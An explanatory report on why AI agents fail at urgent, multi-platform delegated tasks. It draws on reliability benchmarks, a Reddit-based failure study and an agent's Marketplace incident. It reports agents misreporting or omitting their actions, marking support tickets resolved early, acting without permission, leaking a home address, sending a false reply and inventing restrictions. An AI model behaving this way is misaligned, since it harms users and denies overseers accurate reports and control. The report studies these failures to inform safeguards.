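# How AI assistants fail at urgent medical transport, document transfer and international travel booking, and what safeguards these tasks need

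## What does a person hand over when an AI assistant runs a task?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as a web browser, a phone dialler, an email account or a payment card. An assistant can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot built on the same kind of model can answer a question about flights but leaves the user to buy the ticket. Consumer assistants are new. OpenAI launched one in July 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025), and by December 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Google were all competing to handle the same tasks.

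A delegated task is one the user hands to the assistant to carry out, with some discretion over how to do it. Many delegated tasks do little harm when they go wrong. A poor summary of last week's email, for example, wastes a few minutes. But a mistake in getting a sick person to hospital, filing a document before an office closes or buying flights through several countries can be expensive or dangerous, and the user may not learn of it until it is too late to fix.

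### The working loop

The language model inside an assistant only produces text, so it cannot press a button itself. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for requests to use them.

When a user asks an assistant to book a car in for a service next week, the model reads the request along with whatever else the harness supplies, perhaps the user's calendar and notes from earlier conversations. It drafts a plan to find the garage, look for a free morning, phone, and put the appointment in the calendar. Then it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. If the garage has nothing before Thursday, the model changes the plan and writes another call. The cycle repeats, sometimes a handful of times and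 sometimes hundreds, until the model stops calling tools and writes to tell the user that the car is booked for Thursday at nine.

The model learns about the outside world only through what its tools return. If the garage's web form drops the booking without showing an error, which is a silent failure, the model gets no signal to stop. The model also writes the closing message, so that message is not a receipt from the garage. If the model writes that something happened when it didn't, the user has received a false completion report. Detecting a false report takes verification, which means checking the outcome in the system that holds the record, here the garage's own diary.

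An assistant's tools determine what it can observe. The 2025 ChatGPT agent could read the web, command-line output and the user's messages, and it could act in a browser and on the command line, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. An assistant with those tools can see that a web page now reads "request received", but it would have to infer whether anyone has looked at the request.

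### Execution, judgement and authority

A user could make nearly every decision and hand over only the typing, as in "Buy seat 14C on the 18:05 to London at the price on my screen." Hardly anyone wants to instruct an assistant that way, because making those decisions is most of the job.

Real requests are vaguer, so they leave decisions to the assistant. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of what users complain about when they delegate, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this unavoidable. People give short, high-level instructions, so the agent has to interpret the task, choose the actions and decide how to report them. With the car, the agent has to decide whether "a service" means the cheapest garage or the one the family has used for years, whether to accept the garage's offer of a brake inspection for another $90, and whether to tell the user about it. An assistant can get the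 car serviced in a way the car's owner would have refused, so Mittal and colleagues define failure by the user's expectations of how the work should go and leave out cases where the agent simply lacked the skill.

Besides the judgement to decide what to do, a user can hand over authority, which makes the assistant's decisions count with other people. Users give an assistant this authority through a saved card, a password or permission to send email in their name. An assistant that searches for flights and recommends one uses judgement but has no authority to buy, while one that buys exactly the seat named above has authority but needs almost no judgement. Difficult tasks need both. An assistant overreaches when it acts beyond what the user authorised, although the limit can be hard to identify afterwards if the user never set one.

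The products' permission settings deal mostly with authority. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users of the company's assistant, Muse, can choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. That choice does not determine what the assistant should write, or to whom. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card whose options can include refusing an action, allowing it once, and "Always allow". Another option approves the current action and future low-risk ones on the same account. A user who picks it has agreed to actions that nobody has described yet, and something other than the user will have to decide which ones are low-risk.

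Deciding whether to ask the user for permission is itself partly a matter of judgement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes a December 2026 post in which OpenAI wrote that its assistant had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" while still checking before important actions. That is probably considerate for most errands, but someone has to decide which actions are important and whether approval of one hotel last month covers a different hotel today. The AI Agent Index records that the 2025 ChatGPT agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue without a reply, though certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, required the user's input.

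A confirmation, in which the user must approve a stated action before the assistant takes it, gives the user back some authority. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature* describes how users of ChatGPT's wallet can check the items, the total and the means of payment, then complete the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A confirmation gives back less of the judgement, because the user sees the option the assistant picked but may see little of what it passed over.

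### What the assistants can do in late 2026, and who uses them

Google launched its assistant as Gemini Spark in May 2026 and renamed it Tasks in October. On 17 November, Google made it free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Meta launched Muse in September. Later that month, OpenAI introduced its assistants, called Dots, to people on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

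All three run in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. They differ more in what they can access. Dots connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), and can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that they can also take control of the user's own PC. Muse fills in forms in its own browser, and Meta advertises it for booking travel and negotiating on a person's behalf. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* lists more than 50 outside apps that Gemini can connect to, including the ride-hailing company Lyft, and each connection stays off until the user turns it on. Gemini can also phone businesses in the United States, except in five states. An earlier Google feature, previewed in Google's *Let Gemini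 handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), books a ride home from inside the apps on certain phones.

Booking an ordinary ride, completing an upload form and buying a plane ticket are each advertised as something at least one of these products can do. The makers have also built in safeguards. Meta promises that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and that it shows a full trail of what it has done and plans to do. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), which announced the launch of Spark, makes much the same promise about spending and email. Dots are getting an activity view where users can follow tasks and stop them.

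Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Google also concedes Gemini still makes mistakes and sometimes passes the final click back to the user. Returning control to a person, with what that person needs in order to continue, is a handover. It is a small nuisance when booking a restaurant table, but it can make a task with a deadline fail, because the user may have put the phone away, believing the assistant is handling it.

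More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada tried Muse in its first month and a half, and roughly a quarter of them used it daily, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. Over 25% had shopped with it, and the average purchase was more than $200. These are the company's own numbers for a new product, and they count people who were trying it out, but they show that a fair number of people will involve an assistant in spending their money.

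AI agents booked only four rides and placed 500 food orders through the ride-hailing and delivery company Uber in the week of Halloween 2026, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries that week, so agents accounted for about one in 635,000. The rival delivery service DoorDash had received only a few hundred agent orders.

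Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite dish takes 90. etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026) reads these figures as a sign that an agent saves almost no time. That seems right for someone booking their own ride on the spot, but less so for longer tasks. Buying three connecting flights can take an evening, and arranging a ride for a relative in another city involves much more than tapping a button. Uber's count of four assistant-booked rides in a week may also be low, since an assistant that taps through the app on the user's own phone could look to Uber like the user. Still, four rides are far too few to show how often an assistant sends the car to the wrong door, so any estimate for urgent journeys has to rely on evidence from other kinds of task.

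### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, and no real person or incident stands behind them.

In case A, a woman's father is short of breath. She lives in another city and asks her assistant to get him to hospital.

In case B, a user has a signed 40-page medical file in a chat app. A consulate needs it, and the user asks the assistant to upload it to the consulate's portal before 17:00.

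In case C, a user asks the assistant to book a trip for two people from Chicago to London, then Istanbul, then Delhi. The trip takes three tickets, each from a different seller.

Each request fits in one sentence and leaves a good deal to the assistant's judgement. The daughter has not said whether she means an ambulance or a car. The user in case B has not said what to do if the portal rejects a file of that size, and the travellers have not said how long a connection they will accept.

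The cases have four features in common. Each task has a deadline, set by a schedule or by a patient's condition, and every pause for confirmation uses up some of the time left. Each also involves irreversible actions, which nobody can undo, or can undo only with serious loss. Buying a non-refundable ticket is one example, and disclosing private information is another. After Muse leaked a user's address online, nothing could make strangers forget it. Each task also runs across several platforms, meaning separate apps, websites or company systems with their own accounts, rules and records. The chat app isn't connected to the consulate, and the airline that flies to London may have no record that its passengers hold another company's ticket to Istanbul. Finally, the user cannot easily see the result, because the assistant's message arrives on the phone while the facts are held at a hospital's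 admissions desk, in a consulate's database or in a seller's booking system.

We can find which feature matters most in a case by considering the case without it. If the daughter in case A had a whole day, she could correct almost any mistake. She could ring her father, cancel the wrong car and call a neighbour. But a breathless man may have only minutes, so the deadline matters most, and the distance between the two cities makes it worse.

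In case B, the user's inability to see the result probably matters more than the 17:00 limit. If the user could see at 16:30 what the consular officer will see, there would be half an hour to fix a missing page or a file under the wrong name. Without that view, the user may think everything is in order until the consulate reports the problem a week later.

The main difficulty in Case C is that some actions can't be undone. The assistant may have to pay for the first flight before it can confirm that the third still has two seats. If every ticket were fully refundable, a wrong date would mean only some annoyance and an hour of rebooking. A second difficulty, almost as serious, is that the bookings are spread over several platforms, and each seller is responsible only for its own ticket, not the whole journey.

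## Why do tasks made of easy steps fail so often?

Each step in case C is easy. For each of the three tickets, the assistant has to find a flight, check that two seats remain, allow enough time for the connection, enter two passengers' names, pay, and save the booking reference. A good assistant will get any one of these steps right nearly every time. But there are about 20 of them, and one wrong date or misspelt name can ruin the trip.

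### The arithmetic of many steps

If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. For 20 steps at 0.99 each, that is about 0.82, so an assistant that gets one step in a hundred wrong would fail on nearly one trip in five.

In theory, checking each step helps a lot. Suppose a check after every step catches 90% of errors and is followed by one retry with the same 99% chance of success. A step can then succeed either at the first attempt or on the retry after a caught error, with a total probability of 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.9989. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then about 0.98. The table gives the chance that the whole task succeeds for some other values.

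| Steps | 0.99 per step | 0.99, with check and retry | 0.95 per step | 0.95, with check and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

These figures assume that errors are independent, but they seldom are. If the travellers write 03/04 to mean 4 March, an assistant that reads it as 3 April will probably do so again on the retry, and a check by the same model may well miss the mistake. If only one retry in four succeeded, the 0.98 would fall to 0.86, not much better than having no check at all. Retries can also cause new errors, such as paying for the same ticket twice.

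The formula p^n also leaves out how the misread date affects later steps. Once the assistant has the wrong day, it can get everything else right, including the airports, names and card, and still buy three useless tickets, even though 19 of the 20 steps would count as successes if scored separately.

In other respects the formula is too pessimistic. An assistant that mistypes "Istanbul" gets an empty results page and corrects the spelling within a few seconds. The total number of errors probably matters less than the number that produce no visible sign.

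The remaining failures also vary in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the harm from agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. In a success rate, a bad seat and a missed flight home count the same if both break the user's instructions.

### Two kinds of 80%

An average success rate also doesn't measure whether the same request will work again. Researchers therefore use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If task t succeeds with probability p_t on each attempt, pass^k is the average of (p_t)^k over all tasks.

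Two assistants can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in how likely they are to complete the same task four times out of four. If an assistant has an 80% chance on every attempt at any task, that probability is 0.8^4, or 0.41. It is 0.80 for an assistant that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer the assistant that fails predictably, because developers can find the tasks it fails and put guardrails around them. That is a good argument for developers, but a user whose task is among the fifth that always fail may disagree, since trying again will never help. With the erratic assistant, a second try would fix four failures in five, if the user knew the first had failed.

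To find out which kind real agents resemble, the Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. In the second, from the τ-bench benchmark, the agent handles airline customer service, changing bookings or issuing refunds for a simulated customer. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

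The team ran each task five times and scored its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and would score 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The team's first formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction, which supersedes the much lower consistency figures in the early preprint.

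OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs on the airline tasks and scored 0.829 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An assistant with an 80% chance of success on every task would average a consistency score of about 0.49 over five runs, so GPT-5.5 is much closer to an assistant that gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Together, the two figures imply that when GPT-5.5 failed a task, a new run succeeded only about one time in four. This is a rough estimate from 26 tasks, and it applies to whole tasks rather than single steps, but it is far below the 99% chance of success that the arithmetic gave a retry.

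Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, succeeded in 60.3% of runs with a consistency of 0.795. GPT-5.5 completes many more tasks but is only slightly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of a model's confidence, improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

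GAIA is the less orderly of the two settings, because the open web allows thousands of sensible moves where an airline's booking system allows only a few. On a broader consistency score that also covers choice of actions and use of resources, GPT-5.5 gets 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

That difference probably explains the results when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most of the leading models coped on the airline tasks, because a slightly different reading still led to the same few tools. On GAIA, several did markedly worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading can send the agent off on another web search, and that each later step then adds to the original misunderstanding, as with the misread date.

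The same models handled technical faults well. When the team made logins and tool calls fail at random, most agents retried or found another way, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on the airline tasks. The models were worse at judging their own work. GPT-5.5 rated its confidence after each airline task. When a successful run was paired with a failed one, it had rated the successful run higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A check that relies on the model's own confidence would therefore struggle to catch anywhere near 90% of errors.

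### Wrong answers without an error

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also tests faults that are harder to notice than a failed login because they produce no error message. It has 327 retail tasks in which the agent must work, for example, from a customer's details to an order and then to a refund. The agent has to search for the right tools among 1,665, and every task takes at least five different tool calls, each of which may need the result of an earlier one.

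Without interference, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 52%. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution grew longer, as expected from p^n.

The researchers then replaced some of the tools an agent needed with substitutes. Some substitutes returned an error message, some returned a wrong value without warning, and others did a related but different job. At least one working route to the answer always remained. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. The last figure reflects the long route as well as the bad tools, so it does not isolate the effect of silent errors.

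In a separate comparison, the team kept the same tools blocked and changed only how the substitutes behaved. Wrong values returned without an error message did the most damage for all four models. The agents passed these values on to another tool in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%, but no agent passed on an error message as if it were data.

The wrong values were implausible. One tool, for example, gave a customer's refund status as "tuna". An assistant would have far less reason to doubt a consulate's portal that displays "received" and then loses the file, so the benchmark may well understate how often agents accept silent failures in ordinary use.

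In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without any blocking, the model made real progress, then took an unhelpful step and made no further progress. Before 78% of the unhelpful steps in failed runs, the four models analysed had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. These two percentages come from failed runs only, so they don't measure how often an agent slips and then recovers. Most models gained less than five percentage points when the researchers told them to keep looking after a wrong answer.

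The models also differed in how they failed. GPT-5.4 usually reported that it could not find the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong value in 58.8% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly always kept searching without making progress. For a user with a deadline, this difference matters as much as the success rate, because an early report of failure leaves time to phone someone, while a wrong answer does about as much harm as a false completion report.

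### Failing with the facts in hand

A PlanBench-XL task ends when the agent has the right answer, but in daily life somebody still has to act on it. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight simulated worlds, each covering 60 days of someone's housing, work, insurance and family matters. Each world contains 24 targets, which are issues the agent has to discover and deal with, making 192 in total. In one target, an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although an earlier bank receipt shows the payment, and the agent has to resolve the conflict before the cover is at risk.

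The agents received broad responsibilities but no list of targets. Six systems went through every world three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if feedback in the simulation confirmed that the agent had resolved the issue or preserved an option the user would otherwise have lost.

| System | Identified the problem in time, with evidence | Took an accepted action | Succeeded |
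|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-6 Astra ran inside OpenAI's agent software, Codex, while the other five systems shared a common setup, so some of Astra's lead may come from the software. Astra and DeepSeek identified about the same share of problems in time, but Astra acted on more of them. Grok identified half but acted on little more than a quarter. In 1,038 of the 2,096 failures across all six systems (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the key facts before the deadline.

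The researchers looked for the main cause of 1,936 failures, excluding those caused by ordinary limits such as a quota. In 21.3% of the failures they examined, the record didn't establish a specific problem.

In the largest group, 30.2%, the agent lacked information. Sometimes it never fetched a record, and sometimes it read two records on different days and never combined them. Several agents also used up their allowance of record inspections and didn't turn to a comparison tool that could still have shown them the missing facts. In five of the runs the team examined, the agent had already used the tool that way for something else.

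In another 21.3%, the agent failed to use a chance to act, or chose an action that didn't work and failed to adapt it. For example, Gemini was looking after a food business and saw on day 10 that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask about the overlap, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the people concerned could be reached, the overlap was still in the text Gemini read, and a week remained before the deadline, but Gemini never tried again.

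Invented restrictions accounted for 18.9%. On day 19 of one run, Qwen requested a rent review, which was rejected because the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that a second record was missing and saved a note in its memory to retry once the record arrived. Five days later, it was still treating that guess as a rule and waiting for a record that nobody had asked for.

Such a note can strongly affect what a model does. In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave an older Qwen model a false note that it must not contact anyone. The model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials with this note, but in all 60 when the note was corrected to say that inquiries were allowed. It also obeyed genuine bans on contact in all 360 control trials, so the correction did not simply make it ignore restrictions. Correcting a false note takes little work, but someone has to find it first.

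Agents did far better when the reply told them what was wrong. In 99 cases, the simulation sent back a request and named the field to correct and the source to use. The agents sent an acceptable new request before the deadline every time, and 91 of the cases succeeded. This agrees with the Princeton results on technical faults and PlanBench-XL's results on error messages. Platforms can therefore prevent some failures by rejecting requests with a clear explanation instead of a polite but vague reply.

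OptionWorld gives more evidence that errors repeat. Of all failed attempts, 64.8% were on targets that the same system failed in all three runs, compared with about 41% if each system's failures had been random. Different systems often failed on different targets. Among the five systems with a common setup, there were 425 cases in which a system failed a target all three times, and in 305 of them another system succeeded at least once. A second opinion from a different model may therefore help more than another try by the same one, though the researchers did not test this directly.

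### How closely the tests match the three cases

The airline tasks come closest to case C. They involve bookings, fares and customers who leave out information, and Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation in them was a wrong charge or refund. But the agent in τ-bench works for the airline and can look directly into its database, while the assistant in case C is only a customer. Also, no airline task requires the agent to buy from several sellers in turn. GPT-5.5's score of 79.5% is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well an assistant would do in case C, although newer models may have narrowed the gap. Princeton's tracker does not yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

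PlanBench-XL's silent errors are the best match for case B, because the user's main danger is an upload that fails but appears to have worked. The rest of the benchmark is much less similar, since it involves searching through 1,665 tools and case B needs only one file and two platforms. The 11% figure is therefore not a forecast for uploading a document.

OptionWorld reports 122 attempts at tasks with several parties in which the agent understood the problem, consulted both sides and carried out an authorised action that the system accepted, all before the deadline. In 28 of them, the problem remained unsolved. In one mortgage case, a letter granted a pause in payments, but the bank still planned to take the full amount. The agent proposed to treat the letter as decisive and pause the debit itself, and failed. In a successful run, it asked the office in charge to apply the pause. Similarly,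 a consulate can accept a file that doesn't contain what it needs.

OptionWorld's success rates are probably lower than an assistant would achieve in any of the three cases. Its agents had to discover what needed doing among many other matters, whereas the daughter, the user with the medical file and the travellers all say what they want. But OptionWorld's deadlines are generous. An agent that gets no answer on Monday can try again on Tuesday and still be on time.

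That makes case A the hardest to judge from these tests, none of which includes a sick person, a driver at the wrong door or a deadline of a few minutes. Two of the weaknesses might well apply here too. Some models do worse when only the wording of a request changes, and a frightened daughter will not word hers carefully. If an assistant waits for something nobody told it to wait for, such as a reply from the father before it sends help, that one delay could use up all the time he has.

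## Why do users neither foresee nor notice the failures?

From another city, the daughter can't tell whether the assistant has sent her father a car or is still waiting for him to answer a message, because she hears nothing in either case. Users miss failures like this for four reasons. A short request leaves most decisions unstated, so the user never thinks them through. Permissions granted one at a time can combine into one that the user never meant to give. The user can't see the work as it happens. When it ends, the user's main evidence about it is a message the assistant wrote.

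### What a short request leaves out

If asked, the daughter in case A would have opinions on whether the assistant may tell a driver that her father is ill, whether a car in 25 minutes is soon enough, and how long to let her father's phone ring before trying a neighbour. She doesn't give these instructions because she hasn't thought of them. People often discover such preferences only when someone acts against them. For example, one Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues had wanted an agent to recommend changes to a piece of work, but it started rewriting sections itself.

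Following instructions more faithfully helps little when the user hasn't given the relevant instruction. Agents that ignored instructions, strayed from the plan or planned badly accounted for 31% of the failures that Reddit users reported in January 2025 and 21% in June 2026. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them larger and more complex tasks. If so, users may now leave more unsaid in a typical request than they did in early 2025.

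### What experienced users notice and remember

The same study, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft published in October 2026, is also the best evidence here on what users notice. The researchers started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They collected 120 posts that described a failure, sorted them into categories, and then used a language model to search for categories they had missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups, whose names form the acronym MANDATE. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

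| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports actions it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
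| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals data to someone who should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing what the user wanted |

The table reflects what people post about, which is a poor guide to what happens to them, so the researchers also surveyed 73 people who use agents often. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories, said whether they had experienced each failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

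Participants tended to judge more severe failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was -0.61, where -1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relationship. Participants rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without permission and misreporting completed work as both serious and hard to notice. They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 out of 5 for severity, compared with only 1.93 for asking for unnecessary permission.

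The same people gave both ratings, so some may have called a failure serious because they thought they would miss it. Mittal and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Even if it is right, users would still be most worried about the failures they least expect to notice.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. But users can't report failures they never noticed. Thirteen of 16 raters reported an agent that flattered them, which is hard to overlook, while only one of 14 reported a leak of information. A survey of users can't show whether leaks are rare or mostly go undiscovered.

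Even this group remembered past failures less well than expected. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the scenarios, each of the 23 categories matched at least one participant's experience. How often people recalled a category unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it (a correlation of -0.06), and nobody mentioned flattery unprompted. A user who tries to recall past failures before handing over a trip is therefore likely to produce a short, unrepresentative list.

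The numbers come from a narrow sample. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or running models at home, and 77% of the survey's participants worked in software engineering or research. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Nearly half of the 365 ratings were for failures the rater had never experienced, and even ratings based on experience can be odd. Two participants who had thrown away an agent's work, one of whom redid it by hand, both rated the failure near the bottom of the severity scale.

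Ordinary users probably notice less than these participants did. A programmer can compare files line by line before and after the agent has worked on them, and one participant routinely did this instead of trusting the agent's summary. The travellers in case C cannot inspect three sellers' databases in this way.

### How two permissions became a third

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. He was selling a keyboard. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that he entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse had let him choose between allowing messages once and allowing them permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The replies followed a template that contained the address, according to SMARTmania's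 *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

A buyer then made a low offer. Muse accepted it, sent him the address and arranged a pickup for that evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, messaged several times and sent a photo of the entrance. At 9:27 he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account, and only then explained to Robb what had happened.

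Each permission was harmless alone. Sellers on Marketplace routinely enter a pickup address, which is safe while they decide who gets it and when. Automatic replies are also safe if they contain only "yes, it's still available". With both in place, a stranger could get Robb's home address by making an offer, without anyone having to agree, and Robb had never been asked on screen whether he wanted that.

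Like Muse's email setting, the permission controlled whether Muse could send messages but not what they contained. It therefore covered messages that accepted an offer on Marketplace, gave a home address or claimed to be at home. Arntz warns that once a user lets an agent answer messages by itself, it may also give away private details or agree to meetings for that user. The Indian newspaper Mint similarly distinguishes authorising an agent to run a conversation from approving every decision made in it.

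Reading each permission more carefully would help only partly, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Someone who has granted 10 permissions has read 10 descriptions, but those permissions form 45 pairs, and any pair might allow something that neither permission allows alone. In case B, access to the chat app's files and permission to send email are each reasonable, but together they let an assistant email a 40-page medical record to the wrong person.

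### Three accounts of what went wrong

Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the sale nor the release of his address. After going through the records with Meta, he accepted that the disclosure resulted from the permission he had granted. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that he had still expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. These positions are compatible because he had chosen the setting without understanding how much it allowed. He might have objected even to a successful sale, because users often regret an agent's unauthorised step even when they are happy with the result.

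In Meta's first public response, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar reports the company had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that Muse had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Singleton was describing earlier cases, and Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that his statement did not explain this one. Meta later said that its review had found no breach of the privacy settings. According to Robb, the company also promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers.

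That finding is probably correct, but it doesn't cover everything Muse did. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error by the agent. "Allow Always" can't be read as permission to go below a stated minimum, so in at least one of the day's failures Muse didn't follow an explicit instruction.

Muse told Robb when the buyer had arrived and left, wrote that the false reply at 9:27 "is on me", and proposed changing its automatic replies so that they would no longer claim Robb was present without verification. If Muse had the chat history to work from, the times are likely to be right, and anyone with access to the chat can check them. But its account is not good evidence of why the software released the address or treated the pickup as approved, because a language model describes its past behaviour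 in the same way as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits its context. As Mint notes, finding the reason would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

### Work out of sight

Robb could have followed much of this in Muse's activity trail as it happened, but he had handed over his listings so that he wouldn't have to watch them. Such a record mostly helps someone who already suspects a problem.

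Even a user who opens the record may not find the important line. Mittal and colleagues describe the logs in current products as cumbersome because they list events in order without relating them to the user's request. In a log of the keyboard sale, "sent reply" would appear many times, and one of those replies held the address. The researchers would prefer interfaces that group actions under the user's goals and support the final report with evidence such as screenshots. That would have made the pickup much easier to spot. It would help less in case B, where a screenshot of a page that reads "received" looks the same whether or not the consulate has the file.

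Delegation can also keep other people's warnings from reaching the user. The buyer sent several warnings from outside Robb's door, but they went to the account that Muse was running, and Muse answered one of them with a false reassurance. A driver who can't find the father's entrance will message the account that ordered the car, and an airline that can't collect a payment will email the address on the booking. If the assistant handles those messages, the user won't learn of the problem unless the assistant passes it on.

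The buyer was no better informed, because he couldn't reliably tell which messages came from a person. Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With that label, the buyer might have trusted "Yep I'm here!" less and tried to reach Robb another way.

### When the assistant's report is wrong or incomplete

Some false completion reports begin with a failure that the model could not detect. In other cases, the assistant's own record contradicts the report. One Reddit user had an agent change 15 files and later found one unchanged, although the agent had reported changing it. Misreported actions like this made up about a tenth of the failures in the Reddit posts.

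Incentives can make false reports more likely. Another user's team measured an agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that anything was fixed.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because the model misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately which actions it had performed. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The two aims do seem to conflict,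 since a persistent assistant will find a way round the consulate's file limit at 16:55, while a cautious one will stop to ask a user who may not be looking.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work. Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The omissions became more frequent in two tests. In one example, described in Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, the model didn't mention that the file it was supposed to edit was missing.

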